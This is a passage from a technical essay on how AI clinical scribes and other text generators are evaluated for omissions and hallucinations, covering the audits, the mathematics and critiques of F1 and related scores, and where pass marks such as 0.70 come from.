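AI scribes usually work from audio, so they can lose a fact when transcribing the speech or when writing the note. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, had residents read out scripts of 11 real consultations to two commercial scribes and then look for errors in the notes. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played 14 simulated consultations to five scribes and graded the notes against lists of key facts.

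Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, used a general chatbot instead of an AI scribe, giving it transcripts and a one-line prompt to write three notes per consultation. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, played eight acted consultations to seven AI scribes and compared the notes with checked transcripts.

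| Audit | Notes | Omissions as a share of errors | How many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, product A | 22 | 83% | 3.0 per note |
| Biro and colleagues, product B | 22 | 54% | 2.8 per note |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70 | 76.3% | 26.3% of key facts missing or wrong |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 42 | 86.3% | 23.6 per consultation |
| Draper and colleagues | 56 | 83.8% | Median of 1 to 6 omissions per note, depending on the scribe |

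Most errors in every audit were omissions, but the audits are not fully independent. Anderson's and Kernberg's teams share two authors and used the same 14 consultations. Both teams also graded notes against lists of expected facts, which makes omissions easier to count than inventions.

Anderson and colleagues' results come closest to recall as earlier sections defined it. The four paid scribes omitted 13.3% to 18.7% of the key facts, and the free one omitted 34.1%. Outright false entries were much rarer, at 0.9% to 6.9%.

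In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with a much larger sample. They ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. AI models did most of the checking. One model searched each note twelve times and flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough for review. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of those 5,898, and a third broke ties.

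The models confirmed 618 findings, or roughly 265 distinct errors after merging duplicates. Of the notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one confirmed finding. Two clinicians checked 33 of the findings between them and upheld 32.

Wrong statements made up 33.5% of the confirmed findings, additions 29.3% and omissions 23.1%. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes on telephone consultations. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. The omissions included allergies and, for one scribe, the diagnosis the clinician had just explained to the patient.

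The scribes had no access to patient records, and having it might have prevented some of the inventions. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates from the count lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

### Why the rates are not comparable

The unit of counting alone can change the picture. Suppose that a consultation has 110 sentences and a scribe writes a 30-sentence note with one hallucinated sentence. It also omits four facts, each from a different transcript sentence, out of 40 that an expert listed. All of these descriptions would be correct:

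| Unit | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the note or transcript | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| All errors | 20% | 80% |
| Notes with at least one error of this kind | 100% | 100% |
| Listed facts | Not defined | 10% |

The two errors look equally common in the first row, but omissions look four times as common as hallucinations in the second. The third row does not show how many errors there were.

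Studies also differ in what they expect a note to include and how readily they call something an error. Fox and colleagues measured the second difference by having the same model review 1,295 of the possible errors under two instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% when told to reject anything it could defensibly refute, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

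Under the strict standard, the reviewing models confirmed 24.6% of the findings from the search for fabrications but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. If they had confirmed both at the higher rate, omissions would have been the largest group. The models could reject an omission if the fact was unimportant or appeared elsewhere in the note. Fox and colleagues re-examined 40 rejected omissions and found that 10 were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere. Some clinicians would have counted those 10 as errors.

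The number of omissions found also depends on how reviewers look for them. According to Lin and colleagues, clinicians in a study by Kahl and colleagues flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 AI-written chart summaries, or about one omission for every three summaries. When OmitEHR listed ten possible omissions for each summary, at least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of them. The summaries were of different kinds, which may explain some of the gap, but clinicians probably also notice more omissions when they have a list to check.

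Comparisons with human writers have the same problem. Asgari and colleagues say their best prompts produced fewer errors than people do, but they base this on an earlier study that used its own standard and found one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own experiment, clinicians' notes had fewer omissions than the model's.

Two studies that measured the share of notes with an omission got similar results. In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reported an omission in 18% of 356 AI-drafted notes. Fox and colleagues found one in 15.4% of the notes from the three scribes. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the physicians judged their own notes, while Fox and colleagues used a panel of models.

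Most of these systems are also old. The notes from the three scribes date from June and August 2026, but most of the other tests used models from 2023 and 2024 or scribes from around the start of 2025. Newer models may invent and omit less.

### Which error could do more harm

In two of the studies, a hallucination was more likely to be serious than an omission. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. Draper and colleagues had four doctors rate each error from 1 to 5. The average rating was at least 4 for 18.8% of hallucinations, 17.6% of factual inaccuracies and 5.3% of omissions.

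But omissions were so much more common that they still made up most of the serious errors. They accounted for 286 of the 370 major errors (77%) in the CREOLA study and for 60% of the errors that doctors rated 4 or higher in the study by Draper and colleagues.

In the emergency department study, omissions were potentially slightly more harmful on average than hallucinations. A senior physician scored the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 to 7, and the mean was 0.67 for omissions and 0.42 for hallucinations. The scores varied widely and there were only about 50 errors of each kind, so the difference may be due to chance. The most dangerous error, which scored 6, was a hallucination in which GPT-4 filled a redacted gap by attributing vertigo to a likely stroke when the patient had a migraine. Two omissions scored 4, one of which left out that the hospital had activated its emergency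 response for stroke.

Anderson and colleagues found 13 errors that could cause severe harm or death. Nine of them (69%) involved omissions, close to the share of omissions among all errors. The worst error concerned a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. The clinician ordered immediate admission and an intravenous antibiotic, but according to the note, admission would be considered and antibiotics would wait until tests confirmed an infection. The note also omitted the drug's name and dose.

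Average severity depends partly on how many minor omissions reviewers record. A reviewer who notes every missing detail lowers the average even though the serious omissions are just as serious, which is one reason to weight errors by severity. The number of serious errors per note is less affected. In the CREOLA study, notes averaged 0.19 serious hallucinations and 0.64 serious omissions.

All of these figures are doctors' estimates of what an uncorrected error could do. None of the studies followed patients to see what happened, and clinicians are supposed to correct notes before signing them.

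### What a test for hallucinations alone would miss

A test that counted only hallucinations would have found 10% of the errors in the CREOLA study and 23% of the major ones. In the audit by Draper and colleagues, a test that caught both hallucinations and factual inaccuracies would have missed 60% of the severe errors.

Such a test could also favour the wrong scribe. In the audit by Biro and colleagues, product A made about half as many additions or wrong statements as product B (7 against 13) but more omissions (55 against 33), and their totals were similar. The audit covered only 22 notes per product, so the order might change with more notes.

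Developers could misjudge their own changes in the same way. When Asgari and colleagues revised a prompt that produced notes in a fixed format for electronic records, hallucinations in 25 notes fell only from 4 to 3, but major omissions fell from 61 to 0 and minor ones from 130 to 54. In another comparison, the revised structured prompt produced fewer major and minor omissions than the company's original prompt but slightly more hallucinations, mostly minor ones, so a developer who looked only at hallucinations would have kept the original.

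Testing only for omissions would be no safer, because additions and wrong statements made up 63% of the errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed. For example, a scribe can record every fact from a telephone call and still invent a physical examination.

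## How F1 combines the two scores

F1 began as a measure of how badly two sets of documents fail to match. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in the chapter *Evaluation* of the textbook *Information Retrieval*, compared the documents that a search returns with the documents that are relevant. Call the documents in both sets true positives (TP), the irrelevant ones that the search returned false positives (FP), and the relevant ones that it missed false negatives (FN). The effectiveness measure E divides the mismatched documents by the combined size of the two sets:

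E = (FP + FN) ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

E is 0 for a perfect search, so later researchers turned it round and used 1 − E, which is F1:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision *P* is TP ÷ (TP + FP) and recall *R* is TP ÷ (TP + FN). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by TP therefore gives

F1 = 2 ÷ (1/*P* + 1/*R*) = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*),

which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Summary B in the first section has eight correct facts, two invented ones and two omissions, so its F1 is 16/20, or 0.80.

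The measure spread beyond search through the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), which tested systems that extract information from text. In the fourth conference (1992), 17 systems read news articles about terrorism in Latin America and filled in templates with details such as the type of attack, the weapon and the victims. Sundheim explains in *Overview of the Fourth Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference* that the organisers wanted one score to rank the systems. In the previous round, they had no scientific grounds for placing a system with 50% recall and 50% precision above one with 30% recall and 70% precision. F1 gives the first system 0.50 and the second 0.42.

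The letter F seems to have been a mistake. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) repeats an account that the organisers took the name from a different function F in Van Rijsbergen's book.

### Why a harmonic mean

The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of precision and recall gives too high a score to a text that does well on only one of them. The table compares three kinds of mean for the summaries from the first section.

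| Summary | Precision | Recall | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.571 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.822 | 0.818 |

All three means put the summaries in the same order, but the harmonic mean puts A furthest behind. The harmonic mean always lies closer to the lower of the two scores, and it is zero if either is zero. In more extreme cases, the order can depend on which mean is used. A summary that states one of the ten facts correctly and nothing else has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1. Its arithmetic mean is 0.55, higher than that of a summary with 0.5 on both scores, but its F1 is 0.18, lower than the other summary's 0.5.

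Van Rijsbergen's argument for this shape assumes that each further gain in the same score is worth less to users than the one before. Someone may give up one unit of precision to gain one unit of recall, but refuse to give up a second unit of precision for a second unit of recall. If precision and recall are the axes of a graph, the curves joining equally good results must therefore bend towards the origin, as they do for the harmonic mean.

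Christen and colleagues reply that other means, including the geometric mean, also have lines of this shape, so the choice of the harmonic mean looks arbitrary. Van Rijsbergen similarly conceded in 1979 that the theory in his chapter does not lead to a unique measure, and that nothing shows one pair of precision and recall values to be better than another in the way a scale shows which of two masses is heavier. The assumption about users therefore justifies a penalty for imbalance, but not the size of the penalty in F1.

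### The exchange rate between recall and precision

People often describe F1 as giving precision and recall equal weight. That is true only when the two scores are equal. The effect of a small change in each one is

∂F1/∂*R* = 2*P*² ÷ (*P* + *R*)²

∂F1/∂*P* = 2*R*² ÷ (*P* + *R*)²

and dividing the first by the second gives the exchange rate:

value of a small gain in recall ÷ value of the same gain in precision = (*P*/*R*)²

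At a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.50, a small gain in recall raises F1 about 3.6 times as much as an equal gain in precision, since (0.95/0.50)² is about 3.6. Raising recall by 0.01 increases F1 from 0.6552 to 0.6637, while raising precision by 0.01 increases it only to 0.6575. A developer trying to maximize F1 at this point would accept a loss of up to about three and a half points of precision to gain one point of recall.

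The rate varies by text, from 6.25 for summary A to 1 for B and 0.69 for C. Precision is the lower score in C, so improving it raises F1 more than improving recall does. In Santillana's Formula 1 study, the rate was about 3.7 for grok-4.3's Portuguese answers and close to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Grok-4.3's developers would therefore raise F1 more by improving recall, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's would gain about equally from improving either score.

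By the count form, deleting one of summary B's two invented facts raises F1 from 0.80 to 16/19, or 0.84. Adding one of the two missing facts instead raises it to 18/21, or 0.86, because that edit removes an omission and also adds a true positive. As with F1 at *K*, adding a doubtful claim raises expected F1 whenever its chance of correctly supplying a missing fact is more than half the current F1. For summary B, that means any chance above 40%.

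### What beta means

Van Rijsbergen also wanted to allow for users who care more about one score than the other. The general form of E replaces the equal weights on 1/*P* and 1/*R* with α and 1 − α, where α = 1/(β² + 1). Subtracting this E from 1 gives

F-beta = 1 ÷ (α/*P* + (1 − α)/*R*) = (β² + 1)*PR* ÷ (β²*P* + *R*).

The Fβ score with β = 1 is F1. As β approaches zero the score approaches precision, and as β grows it approaches recall. The two common alternatives are F0.5, which favours precision, and F2, which favours recall.

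| Summary | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Under F0.5, summary B overtakes C, and A comes within 0.01 of C despite leaving out six of the ten facts.

A small gain in recall raises F-beta β²(*P*/*R*)² times as much as the same gain in precision, so when precision and recall are equal, it raises F2 four times as much. This differs from the usual explanation of β, which is that recall counts β times as much as precision. Chinchor and Sundheim's *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, for example, describes β = 2 as the setting for recall that is twice as important.

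Van Rijsbergen defines beta more exactly, as the ratio between the two scores at which the user would value a small gain in either one equally. Setting the values of the two gains equal in his formula gives *R*/*P* = β. (The chapter prints the ratio as *P*/*R*, which does not fit the formula.) With β = 2, the gains are worth the same when recall is twice precision, for instance at a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.8. F2 rewards a gain in recall more below that ratio and a gain in precision more above it.

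Beta is therefore not a ratio of costs. Written with counts, the score is

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP ÷ ((1 + β²)TP + FP + β²FN),

so a hospital that considers an omission twice as bad as an invention, and sets β = 2 for that reason, has given omissions four times the weight in the denominator. Even β = √2, which makes that weight 2, would not turn the score into a cost. A cost adds a fixed amount for every error, while the effect of one more error on F-beta depends on how many correct facts and other errors the text already has.

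### When claims and facts are different units

The count form of F1 requires one true-positive count for both precision and recall. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues break the text and the data into the same kind of unit, so they have such a count. Both formulas therefore give their text about Marie Curie an F1 of 0.55.

The count form of F1 uses a single number of true positives, but most evaluations of generated text count supported claims and covered facts separately. These counts can differ because one claim may convey several facts or none. Suppose a summary makes 12 claims, nine of them supported, and covers six of ten listed facts. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60, and their harmonic mean is 0.67. With three unsupported claims and four omissions, the count form gives 0.72 if the true positives are the nine supported claims and 0.63 if they are the six covered facts.

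The gap can be much larger when a model writes many claims for each listed fact. Jafari and colleagues report 7.4 facts and roughly 60 claims per answer for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on LongFact, which implies about 17 supported claims but only about three covered facts. The harmonic mean of the model's average precision and recall is 0.35. The count form would give about 0.42 if the supported claims are used as true positives and about 0.12 if the covered facts are used.

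The harmonic formula is the safe choice, but even with it, F1 no longer measures the overlap of two sets, and an omission and a hallucination no longer have equal weight. In that Gemini example, covering one more fact would raise recall by more than 13 percentage points, while deleting one unsupported claim would raise precision by about half a point.

With separate counts, a summary can also get an F1 of 1.0 by copying its whole source. Its recall is perfect because it omits nothing, and its precision is perfect because the source supports every claim. The same approach fails in search, where returning every document gives perfect recall but very low precision. Limiting the summary's length prevents the perfect score, as does counting supported but irrelevant claims against precision, which Min and colleagues did with biographies.

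### Averaging over documents

An evaluation usually covers many texts, and evaluators commonly get a single F1 for them in one of two ways. They can calculate F1 for each text and average the results, or they can average precision and recall across the texts and put the two means into the F1 formula. Jafari and colleagues used the first method and got an F1 of 4.0% for Llama-3.1-8B's biographies. The second method would have given 6.2%, from a mean precision of 8.0% and a mean recall of 5.0%.

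The mean of the F1 scores of separate texts can equal the F1 computed from mean precision and mean recall but never exceed it, because the harmonic mean is concave. For example, one text might have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2, and another the reverse. Each has an F1 of 0.33, so the mean F1 is also 0.33. Mean precision and mean recall are both 0.6, so the F1 computed from them is 0.6. This second score is higher because averaging first lets high precision or recall in one text offset a low value in the other.

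How F1 is calculated can change a ranking. On LongForm, Jafari and colleagues report an F1 of 8.6% for GPT-4o mini and 8.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Calculating F1 from each model's mean precision and recall instead puts Gemini ahead, with 12.4% to GPT-4o mini's 11.8%.

A third method pools the counts from all the texts before calculating the scores, which gives long texts more influence. If one answer has 50 supported claims out of 100 and another has 10 out of 10, average precision is 0.75 but pooled precision is 60/110, or about 0.55.

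Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, objects to averaging F1. Recall is a proportion of the real items and precision is a proportion of the system's answers, so a suitably weighted average of either is still a proportion of an actual set. F1 is a proportion of an imaginary set whose size is halfway between the number of real items and the number of answers. For generated text, averaging the separate F1 scores still seems the best of the three options, because a doctor reads one patient's summary at a time, and a complete but unreliable summary of one patient does not make up for omissions in another's.

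### Objections to F1

Powers's best-known objection to F1 is that it ignores true negatives, the items a system correctly leaves alone. His example is software that labels words by part of speech. "Water" is a noun about 90% of the time, so a program that always labels it a noun has a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95 without analyzing the sentence. Powers reports that developers commonly raised their F-scores by making systems guess like this, so a better system could score lower.

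The same thing happens with any detector that flags everything. Its recall is 1, its precision equals the share of bad texts in the test set, and its F1 is

2 × share ÷ (1 + share),

which is 0.33 if a fifth of the texts are bad, 0.67 if half are and 0.95 if nine tenths are. An F1 for a hallucination detector therefore means little unless the reader knows how common hallucinations were in the test. The clean texts that a detector passes are its true negatives. An evaluator can count them, and they matter to users, who would otherwise waste time on false alarms.

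The objection is much weaker when F1 scores a text. Here a true negative would be an unsupported statement that the model did not make, or an irrelevant detail that it did not include. Nobody can count the false statements a discharge summary leaves out, and a longer list of them would not make the summary better. Powers accepts that F1 is "not unreasonable" when only one class of item is of interest. Christen and colleagues likewise consider F1 reasonable when the other class is of no interest, but unsuitable for a cancer test, where it matters how many healthy people get the right result.

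Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, raise a different problem. They rewrite F1 as a weighted arithmetic mean:

F1 = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*P*, where *p* = *P* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

The weight on recall, *p*, depends on the system's own results and is 0.71 for summary A, 0.50 for B and 0.45 for C. Hand and Christen argue that the importance of recall should depend on the task and the user, not on the system under test. Christen and colleagues compare the measure to an elastic ruler and consider a comparison fair only when all the systems make the same number of predictions, which for text would mean the same number of claims. They also suggest an ordinary weighted mean with fixed weights, which would be equal if the user has no preference.

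One reply is that the weights shift only because Hand and Christen write F1 as an arithmetic mean. F1 is the same function of precision and recall for every system, and in its harmonic form the weights on 1/*P* and 1/*R* stay at one half. Any score that rises more for a gain from a low starting point will seem to change its weights when written as an arithmetic mean. Fixing the arithmetic mean's weights at one half would also bring back the original problem, since the one-fact summary would again score 0.55 and beat a summary with 0.5 for both precision and recall.

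But the objection does reveal a trade-off between precision and recall that users of F1 rarely choose deliberately. Christen and colleagues interpret the weights as making recall *P*/*R* times as important as precision, or 1.9 times at a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.50. This understates the effect because it treats the weights as fixed, when they change as soon as either score does. The true rate is the square of that ratio, so at these scores a small gain in recall raises F1 about 3.6 times as much as an equal gain in precision. An evaluator who would not defend that rate for the task has a good reason not to rank systems by F1.

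### F-star

A further complaint is that F1 has no plain meaning. Precision and recall can each be read as a probability, but their harmonic mean cannot. Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F\*: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, propose a version that does have a meaning, which they call F-star:

F-star = F1 ÷ (2 − F1) = TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN)

F-star is the share of correct items among all correct, invented and missing items. Summary B's F-star is 8/12, or 0.67, while A's is 0.40 and C's is 0.69. F-star is never higher than the lower of precision and recall, so it tends to look harsher than F1.

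Hand and colleagues point out that F-star always ranks two results in the same order as F1. Averages of the two scores, however, can rank systems differently. If one system has F1 scores of 0 and 1 on two texts and another scores 0.6 on both, the second has the higher mean F1 (0.6 against 0.5), but the first has the higher mean F-star (0.5 against 0.43). F-star also needs a shared count of true positives. When an evaluator counts claims and facts separately, F1 ÷ (2 − F1) can still be calculated, but the result is no longer a proportion of any set of items.

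### Opposite faults with the same score

Neither F1 nor F-star shows which kind of error a system makes. Christen and colleagues give an example of two classifiers that had to pick out the same 300 items from a set of 1,000.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct | Wrongly included | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.942 | 0.650 | 0.769 | 195 | 12 | 105 |
| Second classifier | 0.654 | 0.933 | 0.769 | 280 | 148 | 20 |

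If these were counts of facts in two sets of clinical notes, a clinician correcting the first set would have to delete 12 invented facts and add 105 missing ones. The second set would need 148 deletions and 20 additions. It has 51 more errors but also 85 more correct facts, and F1 balances the two. A clinic that could check every statement against a recording might prefer the second set, while one that passed the notes on unread might find 148 invented facts unacceptable. Christen and colleagues therefore advise researchers never to report F1 without precision and recall.

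The MUC organisers had reached a similar view by 1993. Chinchor and Sundheim write that F had become the metric everyone looked at and was drawing attention away from recall and precision. The organisers made all three metrics unofficial for the fifth conference and adopted an error rate as the main score, with separate rates for missing, spurious and wrong answers.

Invented systems illustrate the change. They have the same error rate, 73%, but make different kinds of error. One gives 25 wrong answers and misses nothing, and another gives five wrong answers and misses 20. The first has an F1 of about 0.30 and the second about 0.37, because a wrong answer lowers both precision and recall while a missing one lowers only recall. At the conference, the error rate and F1 ranked the real systems in the same order, but the change let developers see which kind of error to work on.

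## Where a pass mark such as 0.70 comes from and what it lets through

To decide from an F1 score whether a text or system is acceptable, an evaluator needs a pass mark, the lowest acceptable score. A mark of 0.70 is a familiar choice, but there seems to be no published argument that derives it for generated text. The nearest precedents are studies in which software extracts or classifies information. In most of them, the mark was based on earlier results or given without a reason.

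### Three kinds of threshold

Two other kinds of threshold often have similar values and are easy to mistake for pass marks. A similarity threshold, used inside a metric, sets how similar two pieces of text must be to count as a match. A decision threshold turns a detector's score into a verdict, such as "hallucinated". A pass mark applies only to the finished score.

In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) count an answer as a hallucination if its BERTScore against a reference answer is below 0.7, a threshold they call "empirically chosen". BERTScore measures how close the words of two texts are in meaning. The threshold applies to BERTScore's own F1, which does not measure the share of facts an answer conveys. A threshold of 0.7 also seems low for this scale, since the answers of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, still averaged 0.81 after nine rounds of added irrelevant context.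 The full procedure, which also looks for new facts and missing logical support, flagged all of these answers as hallucinations, so the BERTScore test probably contributed little.

*Consistency Is the Key* (2025) also uses an F1 of this kind, calculated from the words that two statements share. Two statements count as the same fact if their score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 changed the detector's results by less than 0.01 on each of three datasets.

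Other similarity thresholds matter much more. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, asked models for citations and looked them up in CrossRef, a register of publications. A citation counted as real if its title was similar enough to a registered one. They tested three thresholds against a manual check of 115 citations. At 80% similarity, the program accepted 24 invented citations and rejected one real one. At 90%, the threshold they chose, it accepted eight invented citations and rejected three real ones. At 95%, it rejected more real citations, often over a missing subtitle or a formatting difference, and its overall accuracy was no better than at 90%.

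The figures imply that 34 of the 115 citations were real. The program would have counted 57 as real at a similarity threshold of 80% and 39 at 90%, so the measured share of valid citations would fall from 50% to 34% for the same texts. The choice of threshold can therefore determine whether a text reaches its pass mark.

Each detector has its own decision threshold. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, Vectara recommends a threshold of 0.5 for its detector HHEM, which scores each text from 0 (hallucinated) to 1 (consistent with its source). In *HALT-RAG*, Goswami and Kurra (2025) chose the thresholds that gave their detector the highest F1 while keeping its precision at 0.70 or above. They don't explain why they chose 0.70, which allows up to three in ten flags to be false alarms. The resulting thresholds were 0.377 for summaries, 0.395 for answers to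 questions and 0.421 for dialogue.

A decision threshold below 0.5 can be the one that maximizes a detector's F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) derives that, if a detector's scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold is half the best F1 it can reach. HALT-RAG's F1 on summaries was 0.776, and half of that is 0.388, close to the threshold that Goswami and Kurra used. On dialogue, half the F1 is 0.370, so the precision floor probably pushed the threshold up to 0.421.

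### Earlier scores as a standard

*A process‐oriented perspective on pre‐service teachers' self‐efficacy and their motivational messages* gives the most explicit reason for a pass mark of 0.70. It describes a language model that sorts what trainee teachers say in class into categories, such as messages that support pupils' sense of competence. Earlier studies of teachers' speech had reported F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.89, so the researchers set a minimum F1 of 0.70.

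The three categories of supportive messages passed, with scores from 0.73 to 0.80. Three categories of discouraging messages failed, with scores from 0.27 to 0.61, so the researchers left them out of a further analysis. Passing shows only that a classifier does about as well as earlier ones, the weakest of which would have failed.

A well-known figure from information extraction could also have encouraged the choice of 0.70. *Automating data extraction in systematic reviews* (Jonnalagadda, Goyal and Huffman, 2015) reviewed 26 studies of software that extracts data from medical papers and reported F-scores above 70% for most kinds of data. This figure describes what the software achieved and doesn't set a standard, and scores varied widely between tasks. The table gives results from three of those studies, all of which extracted details from abstracts.

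| Detail extracted | F1 |
|---|---|
| Age or gender of participants | 1.00 |
| Number of participants | 0.96 |
| Participants' health status | 0.87 |
| Groups compared in a trial | 0.76 to 0.82 |
| Treatments | 0.49 |
| Outcomes | 0.42 to 0.54 |

The Message Understanding Conferences found similar differences. Sundheim's *Overview of Results of the MUC-6 Evaluation* lists four tasks at the sixth conference, in 1995: finding names, linking mentions of the same thing, describing single entities and filling in a template for a whole event. Chinchor's *Overview of MUC-7/MET-2* explains that the names task covered people, organisations, places, dates and amounts of money. By the last conference, in 1998, systems did relatively well on names and single entities, but linking mentions and describing events still needed more research. A single pass mark would have been easy to meet on some tasks and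 very hard on others.

Recent language models have not removed these differences. In *Abnormal head movements in neurological conditions*, a pipeline of such models extracted details from papers with an F1 of 0.926. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, the better of two models extracted details from patients' charts with a precision of 0.637 and a recall of 0.593, for an F1 of about 0.61. That model found no values for three variables, two of which required clinical judgement.

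*Big Data and Machine Learning to Improve European Grapevine Moth (Lobesia botrana)* states that no specific value makes an F1 score good, but it defends its own model's score of 0.63 by citing another study in which 0.6 was considered satisfactory. Citing earlier scores this way can turn a number into a convention without anyone having argued for it.

### Marks in clinical extraction

Some clinical studies set a higher mark of 0.80. In *Development and validation of a novel model for characterizing migraine outcomes*, Hindiyeh, Riskin and colleagues (2022) built software that reads doctors' notes and rates a patient's migraine on a 10-point scale. They required an average F1 of 0.80 for the features it extracts, such as nausea or a severe headache, and a rating within one point of the human annotators' for at least 70% of visits. They give no reason for choosing 0.80 or 70%.

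The average F1 was 92.0%. According to the text, all 11 features scored above 80%, but the table shows four below it: mild headache (77.7%), severe headache (72.5%), throbbing (77.8%) and pulsating (79.3%). These four lower the average very little because it is weighted by how often each feature occurs, and they make up only 8% of all occurrences. The unweighted average of the 11 scores is 86.1%. Headache severity determines up to seven of the scale's ten points, so the software passed comfortably on average but scored below 80% on features that strongly affect the rating.

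Hindiyeh and colleagues also warn that errors accumulate. If a rating depends on four features and the software gets each one right 90% of the time, all four will be right only 66% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Ground Glass Opacity Features in Patients With Lung Cancer*, kept annotating more radiology notes and retraining their software until its average F1 exceeded 0.8. They don't explain why they chose 0.8, but the choice probably made little difference, because the final scores ranged from 0.92 to 1.00.

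One study, *Identifying Elevated Risk for Future Pain Crises in Sickle-Cell Disease*, did derive a minimum by calculating the F1 that guessing would achieve on its data, in which 36 of 212 patients had a high rate of pain. Tossing a fair coin for each patient gives 0.25, and labelling every patient as high-pain gives 0.29. A model that can't beat these scores is no better than guessing. This minimum is much too low for a pass mark for most purposes, but it has a clear meaning and changes with the data.

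Labelling every case as positive can also give an F1 close to 0.70 when positive cases are common, and it reaches 0.70 once about 54% of cases are positive. In *Can smoking history, peripheral inflammation, and nutritional status discriminate Parkinson's disease?*, 52% of the people in the training data had the disease, so labelling everyone as ill gives an F1 of 0.685. The model's best F1 was 0.740, at a threshold where it wrongly labelled two thirds of the healthy people as ill. HALT-RAG's results imply that half of its test texts contained hallucinations, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of 0.67, not far below the F1 of 0.74 it scored on dialogue.

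### Conventions for agreement between raters

The 0.70 mark may also come partly from the statistics of agreement. In his 1978 textbook on psychological measurement, Nunnally accepts a reliability of 0.70 in early research but asks for at least 0.90 when important decisions depend on a person's score. For content analysis, Krippendorff asks for agreement of 0.80 and allows tentative conclusions at 0.667 or above. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Landis and Koch (1977) call kappa values between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" but admit that their divisions are arbitrary.

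Kappa and F1 are mathematically related. Suppose that two annotators mark passages in a document. Let *a* be the number of passages that both mark, *b* and *c* the numbers that only one or only the other marks, and *d* the number that neither marks. Then

kappa = 2(*ad* − *bc*) ÷ [(*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*)].

When *d* is very large, the terms without *d* hardly matter, and kappa approaches

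2*a* ÷ (2*a* + *b* + *c*),

which is the F1 of one annotator scored against the other. Hripcsak and Rothschild pointed this out in 2005, and *F-measure* (2025), a web page, demonstrates it in code. If the annotators share 70 passages and each marks 30 that the other doesn't, F1 is 0.70. Kappa is 0.47 when neither marks another 100 passages, 0.67 when the number is 1,000 and 0.70 when it is 10,000.

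An evaluator could therefore treat an F1 of 0.70 as "substantial" agreement. But the conventions were meant for judging whether two people apply the same instructions consistently, not for deciding how many facts a discharge summary can safely omit. The formula also requires a single count of shared items, which evaluators of free text often don't have.

Even for raters, 0.70 means different things on different measures. Di Eugenio and Glass point out in *The Kappa Statistic* that kappa depends on how common each label is. In a check by Abu Ahmad and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 72% of the time on whether the evidence supported a claim, but kappa was 0.30. For claims from the arts and humanities, they agreed 73% of the time, with a kappa of 0.06. These annotations would pass a mark of 0.70 on simple agreement but fall far below it on kappa.

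Human agreement can still justify a pass mark if someone measures it for the task. The two clinicians' notes described earlier share seven of their ten facts, so their F1 against each other is 0.70. Requiring 0.90 from a model scored against one of those notes would make little sense. The mark should be higher for notes on which clinicians agree more closely.

### What a mark permits

The formula for F1 gives the worst omission rate that a pass mark allows. If every claim in a text is supported, precision is 1 and F1 is 2*R* ÷ (1 + *R*). Setting this equal to the mark *m* and solving for recall gives

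lowest recall = *m* ÷ (2 − *m*).

The same formula converts F1 into F-star. Because F1 is symmetric in precision and recall, the formula also gives the lowest passing precision for a text that omits nothing. The table adds an example with 40 listed facts, roughly the number that Fox and colleagues' pipeline extracted from a consultation. Each supported claim in the example conveys exactly one fact.

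| Pass mark | Share of facts that may be missing, or of claims that may be unsupported | Most omissions, with no unsupported claims | Most unsupported claims, with no omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 46% | 18 of 40 facts | 34 of 74 claims |
| 0.80 | 33% | 13 of 40 facts | 20 of 60 claims |
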